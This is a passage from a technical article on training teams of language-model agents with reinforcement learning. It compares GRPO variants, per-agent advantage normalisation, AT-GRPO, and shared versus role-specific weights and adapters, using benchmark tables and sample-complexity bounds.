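MAGRPO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this to teams. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes the algorithm as comparing complete team conversations and giving every agent in a conversation the same advantage. The signal is centralised, even though no critic computes it, because it depends on what the whole team did. But it has the credit problem that COMA was designed to solve, since training rewards the tester even if the coder succeeds despite useless tests.

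Critics haven't vanished entirely. *History Matters* (2026) describes two related methods for language-model teams, CoLLM-CC with a centralised critic and CoLLM-DC with decentralised ones.

### Comparing the wrong attempts

GRPO's comparison between attempts can be unfair when agents have different roles. Suppose a team attempts a question eight times and succeeds once. The success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. A verifier acts in all eight attempts, so its squared advantages average 1, as dividing by σ is meant to ensure. But the verifier calls a search agent in only two attempts, one of which is the success. The search agent's advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, and their squares average 3.6, so its updates are nearly twice as large as intended.

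Feng and colleagues show that the general factor, apart from a correction that is usually small, is

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over agent *k*'s own actions. With rewards of 0 and 1, this factor is always 1 if half the attempts succeed. The trouble comes when success is rare or almost certain.

The proposed remedy is to normalise each agent's rewards using that agent's own mean and standard deviation. The search agent's advantages then become +1 and −1. But an agent that acts only once in a group learns nothing from that group, because its reward equals its own mean and its advantage is therefore zero.

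Comparing later turns causes a different problem. A coder's second prompt already contains its first program and the tester's comments, so two attempts at the same question no longer have the same prompt. Suppose a bad edit in attempt A lowers the share of tests passed from 90% to 80%, while a good edit in attempt B raises it from 10% to 50%. Comparing the final scores gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, so training encourages the bad edit.

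Zhao and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called AT-GRPO. At every turn, each agent writes four replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares those four only with each other. The conversation continues from the best one. As with COMA's baseline, everything except the agent's own action stays fixed. But the method needs an immediate score for every reply. For example, a tester's score depends partly on whether a correct reference program passes its tests, and many tasks have no such reference.

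Training on unfair comparisons can make a team perform worse than it did before training. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, an untrained team of 8-billion-parameter models solved 17.6%. Training with ordinary GRPO reduced this to 10.3%, while training with AT-GRPO raised it to 18.1%.

### Shared and role-specific weights on the same tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained two-agent teams with AT-GRPO, once with a shared model and once with a model for each role. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

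| Task | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Path planning | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

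They argue that separate models help in programming, where the coder and tester do different jobs, while a shared model can be better in maths, where the roles overlap. The results with the smaller model mostly fit this. But with the larger model, separate weights did better on both AIME tests, so the overlap between roles can't be the whole explanation. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a seven-point gap is about two problems.

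In the path-planning task, swapping the two trained 1.7-billion-parameter models between roles cut the success rate from 96% to 6%, so the models had clearly specialised. But a shared model also reached 96%, so the team didn't need separate weights to succeed.

Feng and colleagues made the same comparison with two kinds of normalisation. Their maths team has a solver and a verifier, and their search team has a verifier, a search agent and an agent that writes the answer. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

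| Team and model size | Single agent | Shared, GRPO | Separate, GRPO | Shared, own statistics | Separate, own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Maths, 8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |

In the bottom row, sharing leads by 13.5 points under ordinary GRPO, where the team with separate models had learned to stop calling the search agent altogether. When each agent's advantages are computed from its own statistics, separate models lead by 1.3 points. Sharing's apparent lead therefore came from the way GRPO computed the advantages. The gap between shared and separate models is also small elsewhere. Gains this small are hard to justify when they require another full model for every role.

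### When adapters for each role pay off

The case is different for adapters, because they are so small. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared one rank-64 adapter for the whole team with one per role. They trained three kinds of team on maths and programming, using frozen base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In the first, an evaluator can send a generator's answer back for revision. In the second, three voters answer separately and an aggregator decides. The third has a planner, three workers and an agent that combines their answers.

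The table gives the best accuracy in maths during the first 300 training steps.

| Team | Adapters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model, one reply | One | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
| Generator and evaluator | Shared | 29.5 | 50.5 | 65.8 |
| Generator and evaluator | One per role | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| Voters and aggregator | Shared | 28.3 | 46.5 | 59.4 |
| Voters and aggregator | One per role | 28.5 | 50.9 | 68.1 |
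| Planner, workers and combiner | Shared | 31.6 | 52.3 | 69.6 |
| Planner, workers and combiner | One per role | 36.0 | 55.5 | 67.9 |

Across maths and programming, role-specific adapters reached a clearly higher peak score in 13 of 18 comparisons, and the shared adapter did so in one. Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about two points as ties, and they trained each team only once. The generator and evaluator gained most in maths, by seven to ten points. The evaluator learned to send back unfinished answers, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn.

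The shared adapter learned more slowly partly because of how the program weighted the roles. It averaged the training signal over the tokens of each reply, so a short verdict counted as much as a long solution. Averaging over many tokens also cancels much of a long reply's gradient. If the tokens' gradients pointed in unrelated directions, the gradient from a 30-token verdict would be ten times as large as the gradient from a 3,000-token solution.

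To test this, Zeng and colleagues gave longer replies more weight in the 1.7-billion-parameter voting team. The shared adapter then reached 90% of the improvement used for comparison in 136 steps instead of 281, while role-specific adapters took 109. Most of the gap in speed therefore came from this adjustable weighting, not from sharing itself.

With role-specific adapters, the 4-billion-parameter voting team's accuracy fell from 68.1% at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215, slightly below the shared adapter's accuracy at that step. The three voters used one adapter, which the program updated three times per training step, once for each voter's data. In the 1.7-billion-parameter team, merging these into one update kept learning fast and delayed the decline. Without that change, the benefit of role-specific adapters depends on stopping training before accuracy falls.

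Trained teams also need to be compared with a single well-trained model. When Zeng and colleagues put a model trained alone into every role, it matched or beat the trained voting and planning teams. Only the team whose generator and evaluator had their own adapters did better, and not in every test. That team's lead shrank when a single model could write longer answers. At 4 billion parameters, one long reply scored 76.3%, against 75.2% for the team, and used about half as many tokens. At 0.6 billion, the team still led by almost five points.

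None of these experiments trained a model larger than 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much the strongest current models would gain from specialised weights.

### Does a team need less data than one model?

*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* compares upper bounds on the number of samples needed by a single model and by a team of K agents that write successive parts of an answer. The bounds depend on effective dimension, which is *d* for the single model and dᵢ for agent *i*.

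If the parts are independent, the hardest part determines the team's bound. Three agents that each need a third of the single model's dimension then need about a third of the data. If later parts depend on earlier ones, errors can pass down the line, and the ratio of the team's bound to the single model's is roughly

$$K^2\, \frac{\sum_i d_i}{d}$$

With the same three agents, this is 9. To match the single model's bound, each agent would need an effective dimension of only *d*/27.

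Developers could also treat dependent parts as independent and accept some error in the reward. Let α be the largest difference between the true reward and the average of the separate rewards, and ε the permitted loss of performance. The team's bound is then lower only if, leaving out logarithmic terms,

$$\frac{\max_i d_i}{d} \le \left(1 - \frac{2\alpha}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

and ε is greater than 2α. For ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.36, so three equal agents just qualify. At α = 0.025 it falls to 0.25, and they no longer do.

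A small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fits the distinction. Two agents needed less data to learn than a single model did when each solved one of two unrelated school maths problems, but the single model learned more efficiently when one agent wrote the reasoning and the other the final answer.

According to the analysis, parameter sharing changes only constant factors, not the qualitative conclusions. For three agents with dependent tasks and full-size adapters of dimension *d*, the ratio of the team's bound to the single model's is 27 with separate adapters and 9 with a shared one. The saving grows with the number of agents, so it isn't constant in that sense, but the team's bound is still higher.

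These bounds don't account for how training finds good weights. In the analysis, sharing can only reduce the data a team needs, but the shared adapters in Zeng and colleagues' experiments learned more slowly because short replies dominated their updates. The analysis also assumes that each agent writes its part only once. In the generator and evaluator team, the two agents depend on each other heavily, but the evaluator can send a bad answer back before it becomes final. That may be why this team gained the most from joint training, even though the bounds favour a single model when tasks are dependent.
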